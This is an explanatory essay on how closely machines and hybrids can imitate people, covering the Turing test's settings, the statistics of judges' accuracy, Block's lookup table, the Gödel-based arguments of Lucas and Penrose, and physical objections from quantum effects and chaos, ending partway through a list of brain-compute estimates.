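# How closely machines and living-machine hybrids can imitate people, and why the limit is hard to know in advance

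## What would it mean for a machine to imitate a person, and to reach a limit?

An artificial system imitates a person when it produces behaviour like a person's, such as a typed answer, a tone of voice, a choice in an experiment or a way of crossing a room. In the 1960s, a simple rule-based conversation program called ELIZA convinced some of its users that it understood them. Today's language models, neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text, can hold a conversation on almost any subject. Logicians, biologists and computer scientists have all asked whether anything limits how close such imitation can come, but they have often meant different things by the question.

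Much of the confusion comes from mixing up what a system does, how it does it, and whether it has a mind. A system could match everything people say while working in a quite inhuman way, and philosophers disagree about whether it would think.

### Turing's game and his forecast

The usual starting point is *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* by the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950). He wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague to discuss, with one that an experiment could answer. He began with a game in which an interrogator sends written questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version most people know today, the hidden players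 are a person and a machine, and the interrogator has to pick out the person.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, programmers would have computers playing the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. In other words, the machine would mislead at least 30 per cent of judges. This would be moderate success, since a judge who guessed at random would be wrong half the time. Turing thought that a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would be enough. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he said in 1952 that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass an unrestricted version of the test.

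The five minutes and the 70 per cent belong only to Turing's forecast, though people often treat them as rules of the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes both as adjustable. Turing fixed no duration, number of games or scoring rule. Some later writers use the 70 per cent figure as the pass mark, others require the machine to pass for the human more often than chance, and others compare its success with that of the man in the original game. A machine that 40 per cent of judges take for the human passes by the first standard and fails by the second.

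### Four things to fix before "how close" has an answer

Before anyone can say how close an imitation is, they must settle the scoring rule, whom the system imitates (the target), what kinds of evidence reach the judge (the channel), how long the test lasts, and who the judge is.

Turing's machine had an easy target in one respect, because it only had to pass for some plausible person and could invent a job and a home town. Imitating a population is a different task, because a thousand simulated people should differ from one another as much as a thousand real people do. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested language models on a task in which people list words that begin with a given letter. The models mostly listed common words and missed the rare and idiosyncratic ones that set people apart. A single list of common words may look human, even though a thousand such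 lists are too alike to pass for the work of a thousand people. The target can also be one particular individual, who is much harder to imitate because the machine can't make up the details of that person's life.

Turing chose typed messages to separate people's intellectual capacities from their physical ones. He saw little point in dressing up a thinking machine in artificial flesh. Voice, vision and a body would each give the judge more evidence. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad later proposed a "Total Turing Test" for robots with human-like senses and movement.

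Timing is an easily overlooked part of the channel. People recognise a word faster when a related word comes just before it, and the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that a judge with data on such reaction times could tell people from machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Turing put the players behind a teleprinter to exclude this sort of evidence. Experimenters still have to hide timing themselves, since an instant reply of three sentences might be enough to identify the machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran typed games with two hidden players and delayed every message from the machine by one second, plus about 0.3 seconds per character to resemble typing and further time for reading and thinking.

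Their games also show how little evidence a short test provides. The limit was five minutes, and the median game ran to eight messages.

Judges differ too. Turing specified an "average interrogator", but as Jones and Bergen point out, he did not say whether judges should be laypeople or experts, or what incentive they should have to judge correctly. Someone who knows that one of two players is a machine is harder to fool than someone who doesn't know a machine may be involved. In his 1952 version, each member of a jury questions a single hidden player, and Turing worried that jurors would answer "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being wrong.

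The judge may also be a computer program. Many such programs only read a finished text, which puts them at a disadvantage. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that an interrogator can follow up an odd answer, return to an earlier claim or drop a line of questioning that leads nowhere. The best strategy for a judge who can base each question on the last answer is at least as good as the best fixed list of questions, and may be much better.

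### How well the best possible judge can do

Once the target, channel, length and judge are settled, closeness can be expressed as a number. People produce each possible transcript of the test with some probability, and so does the machine. A good imitation has to match people's probabilities, and no single answer has to be the "right" one. Turing gave the example of a digital computer imitating a less exact calculating device. When asked for the value of π, the computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 5, 15, 55, 19 and 6 per cent.

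The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far two such sets of probabilities differ. For each possible transcript x, take the gap between the probability P(x) that a person produces it and the probability M(x) that the machine does. Ignore the sign, add up the gaps and halve the total:

TV = ½ × Σ |P(x) − M(x)|

The result is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when no transcript could come from both sources. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives an equivalent definition of TV as the largest difference between the two sources' probabilities for any one event, such as "the transcript contains a spelling mistake".

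Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether the judge meets the person or the machine, and that the judge knows both sets of probabilities perfectly. The best strategy is to name whichever source was more likely to produce the transcript. On transcript x, this strategy adds half of the larger of P(x) and M(x) to the judge's chance of being right. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. Over all transcripts the averages add up to 1 and the half-gaps add up to TV, which gives:

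accuracy of the best judge = ½ + TV/2

Schnell derives the same result as a minimum error rate, ½(1 − TV), and notes that it is standard in statistical decision theory. It limits how accurate any judge can be. Where people and the machine can both produce a given transcript, no cleverer program can extract information that the transcript does not contain. Interrogators' accuracy also puts a lower bound on the distance. If they are right 70 per cent of the time, as in Turing's forecast, the distance over those five minutes is at least 0.4, and it may well be larger because real interrogators miss things.

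Suppose people use a certain phrase in 50 per cent of their replies, a machine uses it in 60 per cent, and the two are otherwise identical. For a single reply, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, so the best judge is right 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Over 100 independent replies, a person will use the phrase about 50 times and the machine about 60, and the best rule is to answer "machine" at 56 or more. That rule correctly identifies about 86 per cent of people and 82 per cent of machines, or 84 per cent overall. The best judge is right 63 per cent of the time after ten replies and about 99 per cent of the time after 500.

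So a gap that nobody would notice in a short test can be plain in a long one, because the expected difference in the count grows in proportion to the number of replies, while chance variation grows only with its square root. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that the number of samples a judge needs grows as 1/TV². If a developer halves the gap, the judge needs four times as many replies. The paper concludes that detection is nearly always possible with enough samples, unless the two distributions are exactly the same.

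This conclusion depends on some generous assumptions. Replies within one conversation are not independent, and a real judge does not know in advance which phrase to count. More importantly, the example assumes that all people have the same habit. Schnell stresses that there is no single distribution of human writing, since a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft write very differently.

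Suppose instead that half of people use the phrase in 40 per cent of their replies and the other half in 60 per cent. The average is still 50 per cent, and the best judge is still right 55 per cent of the time after one reply. But the machine now behaves exactly like half of the people, so the judge's accuracy never rises above 75 per cent, however long the conversation lasts. The machine has nothing left to improve if its target is a plausible person, but it has failed badly if its target is the population, and a judge who meets a hundred of its simulated people will soon notice that they all have the same habit.

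### People are not perfectly predictable either

Many studies do not use a judge at all. They ask how well a system predicts the answers that people give, and here the people themselves limit the score. Someone who answers "yes" to a question nine times out of ten, at random, cannot be predicted with more than 90 per cent accuracy by anything. This best attainable score is the noise ceiling. (Prediction and imitation come apart here. The best predictor always answers "yes", while a good imitation has to answer "no" one time in ten.)

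*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) estimated such a ceiling from a survey that put the same questions to the same people more than once. It measured how far each person's answer departed from the average answer to that question. Only 61.2 per cent of the variation in these departures was stable. The rest came from people changing their answers between rounds, so even a perfect model of each person would score only 61.2 per cent. The language model in the study fell well short of this, scoring 5.28 per cent, or about 9 per cent of the ceiling. A score of 60 per cent would have been close to perfect, although it might look mediocre to anyone who assumed the maximum was 100.

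What counts as noise depends on what the machine is meant to imitate. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* sets its ceiling on model performance by how much people disagree about the emotion in the same face. That makes sense for a model that gives one answer per face, but a system meant to imitate a population has to reproduce the disagreement too.

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that when a model reaches the ceiling, the data at hand cannot reject it, but more data might still expose a flaw.

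### What people do and how they do it

Judges and prediction scores both measure output imitation, which means matching what people say or choose. Process imitation means matching how people reach those answers or choices: the order of their steps, their errors, the limits of their memory and when they change strategy.

One of Turing's sample exchanges shows the difference. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after a pause of about 30 seconds the answer comes back as 105621. The correct sum is 105721. A person would make this mistake by adding column by column and forgetting to carry the one from the tens. A machine could produce it by working out the right answer and then changing a digit, or by adding in columns with a memory that sometimes drops a carry. A judge could not tell which had happened from one wrong sum, but might be able to from a few hundred, because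 digits changed at random would not follow the pattern of forgotten carries.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes the distinction using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: the problem a system solves, the steps and representations it uses to solve it, and the physical material that carries them out. A machine can resemble people at one level but not the others.

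The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that looks up every response in a giant table written in advance to cover anything someone might say to it. It would produce human output through a process nothing like ours. Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. Not everyone agrees, and measuring output can't settle the dispute because it is about minds.

### Human-like is not the same as human-level

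A human-level system does a task as well as people do, while a human-like system does it the way people do, with similar mistakes, doubts and disagreements. Ying and colleagues stress this difference, and their data show why it matters. They took 30 questions from each of nine tests that developers use to grade AI systems, mostly on social and moral judgement, and gave them to 117 people. On average, people matched the official answer only 69.7 per cent of the time. In a task about whether remarks are supportive, they matched it 45 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. One remark in that task reads "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer is "unsupportive", but people rated it 69 on average, on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive. A system with a perfect score on this test would often judge remarks differently from the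 people it was supposed to resemble.

A machine can therefore fail to imitate people either by falling short of them or by doing things they cannot. Turing expected interrogators to try arithmetic, where a machine's "deadly accuracy" would expose it, and he suggested programming in deliberate mistakes. Knowledge can expose today's machines in the same way. In the games that Jones and Bergen ran, judges were especially accurate when they picked a player as human because that player did not know something.

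Developers can make a system slower or more forgetful much more easily than they can give it an ability it lacks. But to imitate people, they still have to find out which mistakes people make and how often, and improving the system's performance on tasks does not by itself provide that information.

### Three kinds of limit, and the case of hybrids

People who say that machines will never fully imitate us may mean different kinds of limit. A limit in principle is one that no artificial system could pass, however anyone built it. A limit of a method applies to one way of building systems, such as training them on text. A practical limit comes from cost, data, time or engineering.

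Block's table illustrates a limit of a method. The computer scientist Drew McDermott calculated that a table covering a conversation of just 50 exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. Such a table can never be built, but other designs can hold the same conversation without one. The storage that Turing asked for was, by contrast, a practical limit. The Manchester computer of 1950 held about 165,000 binary digits, roughly a six-thousandth of what he thought necessary, and engineers later built computers that held many times more than he asked for.

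A claim that there is a limit in principle is harder to establish, because it covers every machine anyone could ever build, including designs nobody has thought of. No number of failures would prove it, though a single success would refute it. It must also specify the same four settings as any other claim about closeness. Machines might face no limit on passing for a stranger in five minutes of typed chat, but a firm one on passing for a particular person, face to face, for years.

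The word "artificial" is also hard to apply to hybrids, which join living tissue, usually nerve cells, to electronic or mechanical parts. Turing excluded them from his game by admitting only digital computers. He would have liked to allow every engineering technique, but he thought biologists might one day rear a complete human being from a single skin cell, and he did not want to count that as building a thinking machine.

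A hybrid with enough human tissue in the right arrangement would be a person. Its imitation would be perfect, but we would learn little about machines from it. A claim about how closely a hybrid can imitate us therefore has to specify how much of the imitation comes from the tissue and how much from the electronics.

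## Does logic or mathematics rule out full imitation?

Some sceptics hold that logic or mathematics forbids any machine from ever fully imitating people. Any such argument has to account for a simple result, which is that for any test of limited length, some conceivable machine could pass it. The result comes from Ned Block's giant table of replies, which he devised for an argument about intelligence.

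### A table that could pass any finite test

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block started from a typed test that lasts an hour. Nobody can type more than a certain number of characters in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is vast but finite. Block imagined a large team of programmers going through them all and keeping those in which one party's replies make sense throughout. To give that party a definite personality, the programmers might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

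The machine only has to search. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up.

A machine can reply sensibly without imitating anyone. Block admitted that he hadn't shown that his machine could duplicate a real person's responses, though he thought the programmers could use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out what she would say. The machine can imitate a target if its table also stores the probability that the target would give each possible reply at that point in the conversation. If it picks its replies with those probabilities, it produces every transcript exactly as often as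 the target does. The total variation distance is then zero, and the best possible judge does no better than chance. This works equally well for a plausible stranger, a whole population or one particular person.

The test doesn't have to be typed, either. Block argued that the senses have limited resolution, so rounding off light, sound and touch in small enough steps would make no difference to anyone's behaviour. Only a finite number of sequences of sensory input can then occur in a finite time, and a robot could in principle look up a movement for each one. The table only works for tests up to some maximum length, but people have a limit too. Few could pass a test that lasted ninety years, as Block pointed out, and none could pass one that lasted five hundred.

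McDermott's calculation already showed that no one could build such a table, and the same is true even for a much shorter test. Suppose the whole test is 500 characters, which is fewer than a hundred words, and uses only the 26 letters and a space. Each position has 27 possibilities, so there are 27^500 possible strings, or about 10^716. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so if every atom stored one string, only one in every 10^636 strings would fit.

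Most of those strings are gibberish, and leaving them out saves a great deal of space, but the number of sensible conversations still grows very quickly with their length. Block took an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposed arbitrarily that 10^15 of them make sense. On that guess, there are 10^75 possible sequences of five such sentences, which is fewer than the number of atoms. A sixth sentence raises the figure to 10^90, and the 100 sentences of Block's hour-long test raise it to 10^1500. The programmers could save more space by storing the conversations as a branching tree, with each shared opening stored only once, or by using a smaller vocabulary. Block accepted that these methods only delay the point at which there are too many conversations to store.

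His argument about intelligence needed only a logically possible machine, so the table's size did not matter to him. Size matters more for imitation, because someone could fairly object that nobody could build a machine too large for the universe, and that such a machine therefore does not refute a limit on what people can build. The table shows only that logic by itself sets no limit on how closely a machine can match people in a test of fixed length.

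The size is a problem only for machines that store their replies in advance. People work out their replies, so a sceptic who argues for a limit in principle must show either that no computer could do the same, or that people have some ability no machine can match when the test can go on indefinitely.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to find such an ability uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems. A formal system consists of a fixed set of starting assumptions, or axioms, and fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from the theorem that no machine can be a complete model of a mind. His argument runs as follows:

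1. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a definite number of starting assumptions and kinds of operation. Anyone could write these down as the axioms and rules of a formal system. Whatever the machine can put forward as a truth of arithmetic is then something that the system can prove.
2. For any consistent system that includes the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, Gödel showed how to construct a formula, G, that amounts to the statement "this formula cannot be proved in this system".
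3. If the system could prove G, it could also check that proof, and so prove that G is provable. That would contradict G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which is exactly what G states, so G is true.
4. The machine cannot put G forward as true, but a person who has followed the reasoning can see that it is.
5. There is therefore something that the person can do and the machine cannot.

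If an engineer adds G to the machine's axioms, the result is a new machine with a new system, and Gödel's method yields a new formula that this system cannot prove. The same happens if the engineer adds a rule that generates an endless series of such formulas. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent must first specify a machine, and Lucas then finds something it can't do.

The physicist Roger Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that human understanding involves something no computer can calculate, and looked for its source in the quantum physics of the brain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, no computer could have the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle, but the argument has met numerous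 objections.

One of them concerns consistency. Step 3 establishes only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose the machine is an exact model of Lucas. To see that its formula is true, he has to know that he is consistent, but if he is such a machine, he cannot prove this any more than the machine can. The logician Hartley Rogers raised this difficulty, and Lucas discussed it at length.

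Lucas answered that a mind does not need a formal proof of its own consistency, because it can give informal reasons for it and has to assume it in order to think at all. That assumption may be sensible, but it is not enough for step 4, which requires people to *see* that G is true. Lucas himself mentioned naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking and still turned out to contain a contradiction.

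The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested instead that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. A formal system that contains a contradiction can prove any statement, including G, so the theorem does not apply to it. Lucas replied that people are fallible rather than inconsistent, because they usually withdraw one of two contradictory claims when they notice the conflict, and they aren't willing to assert just anything.

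That seems right about people, but a machine can also make guesses and retract them. Lucas replied that a machine must follow rules to revise its beliefs, and that he could construct a new G for those rules. But he still has to assume that the machine's considered assertions never contradict one another. A machine that imitates people doesn't need to meet that condition, because people don't reliably meet it.

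The argument has even less force against output imitation. If a judge asks whether a certain machine's G is true, most people will not understand the question, and a logician will probably say "yes, if the machine is consistent". A machine can type either response, because Gödel's theorem does not prevent a computer from printing a true statement that it cannot prove. People also could not carry out step 4 in practice for a large modern system. G has to encode all the machine's rules, and for a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, no human could read G written out in full.

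Lucas conceded that engineers could build a machine to simulate "any desired piece of mind-like behaviour", and denied only that one machine could simulate every piece. He saw no contradiction in this, just as every number has a larger one but no number is larger than all the others. Since a test of fixed length examines only a piece of behaviour, his argument does not rule out building a machine that passes it.

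He also accepted that people might create artificial minds. If a very complicated device answered the Gödel question correctly, he would say that its builders had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine in his sense. His conclusion, if it holds, therefore applies only to systems that follow definite rules, not to every artificial system people might build.

### Turing's replies, and Lovelace's objection

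Turing considered the mathematical objection in 1950. He accepted that for any particular machine, there are questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. In one of his examples, a questioner describes a second machine to the first and asks whether the second will ever answer "yes" to any question. For some descriptions, the first machine cannot answer correctly.

But he said nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. People often give wrong answers themselves, so they have little reason to feel superior when they catch a machine in an error. The "petty triumph" would also be over only one machine, and another might answer the same question correctly.

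Lucas thought this missed the point. He was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are better, so even a trivial difference would be enough. He had a point about the nature of minds, but a judge in the imitation game needs more than a trivial difference. The judge has to find a question that defeats this particular machine, without having seen its program, and people must answer that question differently.

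A much older objection concerns originality. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

Turing replied to two versions of this objection. The first is that machines never do anything really new. He doubted that people could be sure they had either, since their original work might have grown from what others had taught them. The second is that machines never surprise us. Turing said that they often surprised him, largely because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought that view rested on a mistaken belief that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. A programmer who wrote every line of a chess program may still lose to it. Turing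 also proposed building a machine that learned as a child does, and he expected its teacher to know little about what went on inside it.

Block's table makes a useful test case here, because Lovelace's description fits it exactly. If the table produces a clever pun, then some programmer thought of that pun and stored it. The table would pass the test all the same. Whether a machine originates anything is a question about where its behaviour comes from, and a judge who sees only the behaviour can't tell. (Block did not think that all machines were like his table. If engineers built one that could learn and solve problems, he said, its intelligence would be its own.)

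### Is the brain too complex to model?

Block also imagined a machine that works out what a person would type by calculating the movement of every particle in their body, or just the changes in every neuron. It stores no conversations. Because it solves the same equations repeatedly, it might be able to run for a year on the equipment it needs for an hour.

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that nobody can ever create such a model. They rest their case on two premises:

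- Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system.
- Nobody can model systems of this sort mathematically in a way that allows them to operate inside a computer.

They conclude that human-level artificial intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons, and compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They think engineers will never match even the general intelligence of a crow.

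In a complex system, as they use the term, averaging behaviour over time and space loses information, and what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. A model fitted to the system's past therefore fails to predict its future. Turbulence in a fluid is one of their simplest examples. They also hold that the only way to reach human-level intelligence is a software emulation of the human "neurocognitive system", which would require a model that predicts what that system does. Their argument needs this claim because an engineer might otherwise reach human-level intelligence without copying the brain.

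Imitating a person requires much less than predicting what that person will do. A forecaster can't say whether it will rain in Glasgow on a particular day three months from now, but a computer can use equations similar to those used in forecasting to generate three months of weather that looks like Glasgow's. Similarly, a machine could behave as a person plausibly might without predicting what any particular brain will do.

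The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2024) disputes the second premise in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith conflate the claim that no mathematical methods for modelling complex systems are currently known with the stronger claim that there cannot be any. Only the stronger claim supports their conclusion, and he finds that they defend it with evidence for the weaker one, such as the failures of existing methods. They also appeal to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought the necessary advance in mathematics would never come. Rapaport doubts that physicists before Newton could have foreseen calculus either.

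He contrasts this with Turing's proof about the halting problem, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves cite as an example of mathematical impossibility. The problem is to write a program that can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose someone has written one. A programmer can then build a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite. That prediction is always wrong, so the first program cannot exist. The proof covers every program anyone could write, including those that use methods nobody has yet thought of, and Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof about the brain.

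Rapaport (2022) puts the general point more strongly in an earlier draft, *Will AI Succeed?*, arguing that because computability is a mathematical notion, only a logical or mathematical argument can prove that some part of human thought is not computable. No such argument has been generally accepted, as the halting proof has.

This standard is hard to meet, and it puts the burden of proof entirely on the sceptic. That seems fair for a claim of mathematical impossibility. But the lack of a proof shouldn't be treated as evidence that engineers will succeed, and Rapaport claims only that there is no known logical reason why they won't. The obstacles that Landgrebe and Smith describe could still severely limit imitation in practice. Rapaport also thinks that today's language models only appear to understand and reason, though a judge of output imitation has only that appearance to go on.

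Mathematicians have proved plenty of other things to be impossible. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than 40 results and conjectures that matter for artificial intelligence, and mark which of them have proofs. The list includes Gödel's and Turing's theorems, but no theorem that a machine cannot behave like a person. (Brcic and Yampolskiy were not looking for one, as they assume from the outset that intelligent behaviour is computable.)

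Some of the proven results do bear on process imitation. If two different inner structures produce exactly the same observable data, no amount of that data can show which one produced it. Someone who recorded everything a person said might therefore be unable to work out how the person arrived at it. This would not stop a machine from matching what the person says.

### Five kinds of sceptical argument

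Disputes about what language models can do often mix claims about computers in general with claims about one way of training these models. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts the sceptics' arguments by the kind of limit each would establish if correct.

| Kind of argument | What it claims about language on a human level |
|---|---|
| Computability | No computer can produce it, however much time and memory it has. |
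| Complexity | A computer could produce it, but only with an impossibly large amount of computation. |
| Learnability | A computer could produce it efficiently, but language models cannot learn to do so from any feasible amount of data. |
| Representational capacity | Language models cannot contain the mechanism that produces it. |
| Category error | Producing it is not a computational process at all. |

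Guerzhoy classes Lovelace's remark and the direct form of the argument from Gödel under computability. He classes an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor under complexity. Fodor argues that human thought requires a solution to the "frame problem", which is roughly the problem of working out what a new fact changes and what stays the same. The general problem is intractable, but nobody claims that people always solve it exactly, so Guerzhoy reads Fodor as saying only that human-level language *may* be out of reach.

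The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues compared language models to "stochastic parrots". Guerzhoy takes this as a comparison with n-gram models, which are older, simpler programs that choose each word by counting which words followed the previous few in their training text. Because an n-gram model looks back only a fixed number of words, it cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length, so he treats the comparison as an argument about representational capacity. Bender and Alexander Koller also claim that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn its meaning, which Guerzhoy considers a category error. If Bender and Koller are right, a language model might still match what people write, but this would not be evidence that it understood any of the text.

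Guerzhoy found that surprisingly many arguments are about learnability, even when they seem to be about something else. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, argues that intelligent systems need a world model, an internal representation of how the world works, and that language models do not have one. Mathematicians have shown that large enough neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, so a network could probably contain a world model. LeCun's argument therefore depends on whether training on text would produce one, which is still an open question. The most explicit argument of this kind is a claimed proof by Iris van Rooij and colleagues that human-like behaviour cannot be learned in this way, though Guerzhoy argues that it proves something narrower.

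The finding depends partly on his method. By default, he treats a sceptic's claim that language models lack some mechanism as a claim about learning, and another reader might have sorted several of the arguments differently. He also acknowledges that making informal arguments precise loses nuance, and that even the arguments he can state precisely are far from being proved.

Guerzhoy adds his own argument against claims of intractability. These claims usually assume that P ≠ NP, a widely believed but unproven conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though proposed solutions are easy to check. Physical processes on Earth have already produced beings who talk. If producing such beings is intractable, he argues, then either the conjecture is false or their appearance on Earth was exponentially unlikely.

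This is less decisive than it looks. Intractability describes how quickly the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, so a single success at one size does not refute a claim of intractability. Evolution also had a whole planet and billions of years. Its success shows that matter can produce human conversation, but not how much data or computation engineers would need to do the same. Guerzhoy's paper deals only with language models, so a sound argument about what they can learn from text would establish only a limit of that method.

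## Does the brain do something that only living tissue can do?

Every human brain shows that matter can produce human behaviour, but perhaps only living matter can. Several scientists and philosophers think the brain has something computers lack, such as quantum effects, continuous signals, chaotic activity or life itself. Any of these would limit imitation only if it affected what people do and no machine could produce the same effect by other means.

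### Quantum effects

If Roger Penrose's conclusion from Gödel's theorem is right, some physical process in the brain must do what no computer can. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process happens in microtubules, hollow cylinders about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. Their walls are made of protein units that can switch between two states. Quantum mechanics also allows a superposition, a combination of both states. *Quantum Models of Mind* describes the Penrose-Hameroff model, in which microtubules carry out quantum computing until a gravitational effect ends the superposition and produces consciousness.

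Superpositions are fragile. A passing particle can carry away information about which state a system is in, and the system then behaves like an ordinary object in one state or the other. Physicists call this decoherence. A quantum computer in the brain would need superpositions that last as long as its calculations.

The physicist Max Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how long quantum superpositions in the brain would last. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be on both sides of its membrane at once. A single collision between one of them and another ion or a water molecule would reveal that ion's position and end the superposition. If each of N ions has Λ collisions a second, the superposition lasts about 1/(NΛ) seconds, which Tegmark put at 10^-20 seconds. For microtubules,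 he considered an electrical disturbance moving along the tube. He left out collisions with water, because supporters of the microtubule model had argued that the water there might be unusually ordered, and still estimated that the superposition would last only about 10^-13 seconds. Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second, which is at least a hundred billion times longer.

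These estimates are rough, but a factor of a hundred billion leaves a lot of room for error. Hameroff and the physicist Jack Tuszynski criticised the calculation, though *Quantum Models of Mind* reports that their criticism contains a mistake about temperature. Another physicist, Henry Stapp, replied in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000) that his own quantum theory of the mind relies on decoherence and does not use the effects a quantum computer would need. Tegmark's estimate therefore counts against quantum computing in the brain, but not against every quantum theory of the mind.

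Even if Penrose and Hameroff were right about microtubules, quantum computing in the brain would not by itself prevent machines from imitating people. Engineers can build quantum computers too, and an ordinary computer can calculate anything that a quantum computer can, although it may take far longer. Penrose's argument also depends on the claim that the gravitational effect follows no rule a computer could calculate. His main reason for believing this is the argument from Gödel's theorem, which has the weaknesses already described.

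### Continuous signals and chaos

Another objection is that signals in the brain vary continuously, while a digital computer moves between separate states. In 1950, Turing accepted that a small error in the size of one nerve impulse might make a large difference to the next, but he thought an interrogator could not exploit this, because a digital computer can give the same spread of answers as a continuous machine. If asked for the value of π, for example, it could choose at random among several values close to 3.14.

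Noise in the brain strengthens his reply. Molecules constantly jostle a neuron's membrane, so the hundredth decimal place of its voltage has no reliable effect. A computer can track the digits that do have one and replace the rest with random numbers.

Chaos makes the objection harder to dismiss, because in a chaotic system even the hundredth decimal place eventually matters. A simple example is to take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply the result by four, and repeat. The gap between two nearby starting numbers doubles at each step on average, so two sequences that start a billionth apart are unrelated after about 30 steps. A computer that rounds to 16 digits can't predict the true sequence beyond about 50 steps, but it can still produce a typical one. For almost any starting number, the true sequence spends a third of its time below 0.25, and the computer's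 rounded version does much the same.

Predicting one particular brain may be just as hopeless, and Landgrebe and Smith's argument is strongest on this point. But as with Glasgow's weather, imitation doesn't require such prediction, even when the target is one individual. If Anna lived through the same morning twice, with a few ions in different places the second time, she might say different things. A judge reading a transcript can assess whether a remark is typical of Anna, but not whether it is exactly what she would have said that morning.

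However, chaos does not make it easier to learn what people typically do, or what Anna typically does, and learning this may take a great deal of data.

### Exact copies of one person

A perfect copy of Anna's brain would be a more ambitious goal. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that people who think such copying is impossible need to name a principle that would prevent it even a million years from now, not just list practical difficulties.

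His candidate is the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, according to which no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a device correctly copies two clearly distinct states, A and B. Because quantum mechanics is linear, the device must turn a superposition of A and B into a superposition of "two As" and "two Bs". Checking whether each output is A or B would then always give matching results. True copies would be independent and sometimes give different results, so the device has not copied the superposition.

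The theorem matters for copying people only if unknown quantum states in the brain affect people's behaviour. Aaronson calls these hypothetical states "freebits". They would have to be quantum because a machine could in principle copy ordinary information without disturbing the brain. The brain would also have to amplify them enough to change behaviour. Tegmark summarises an argument by Stapp that suggests how this might happen. The pattern of activity into which a brain settles may depend on a small number of synapses (the junctions between neurons), and those may depend on the positions of a few calcium atoms.

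Aaronson admits that this is a lot to assume. He doesn't think current science rules it out, but he presents it as what someone who believes copying is impossible seems forced to accept, not as established fact. If it is correct, nobody could build a copy of Anna that was certain to do what she does next. But a machine that only had to pass for some plausible person would not need anyone's freebits.

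### How much computing would it take?

A brain might do nothing that computers cannot do in principle and still be far beyond any computer that people can afford. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, examined this for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He measured computing power in FLOP/s, which is the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs each second, and considered four methods of estimating it:

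- Work out how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks.
- Take a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as some of the processing in the retina, and scale up to the whole brain.
- Use the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to find the most computation it could be doing.
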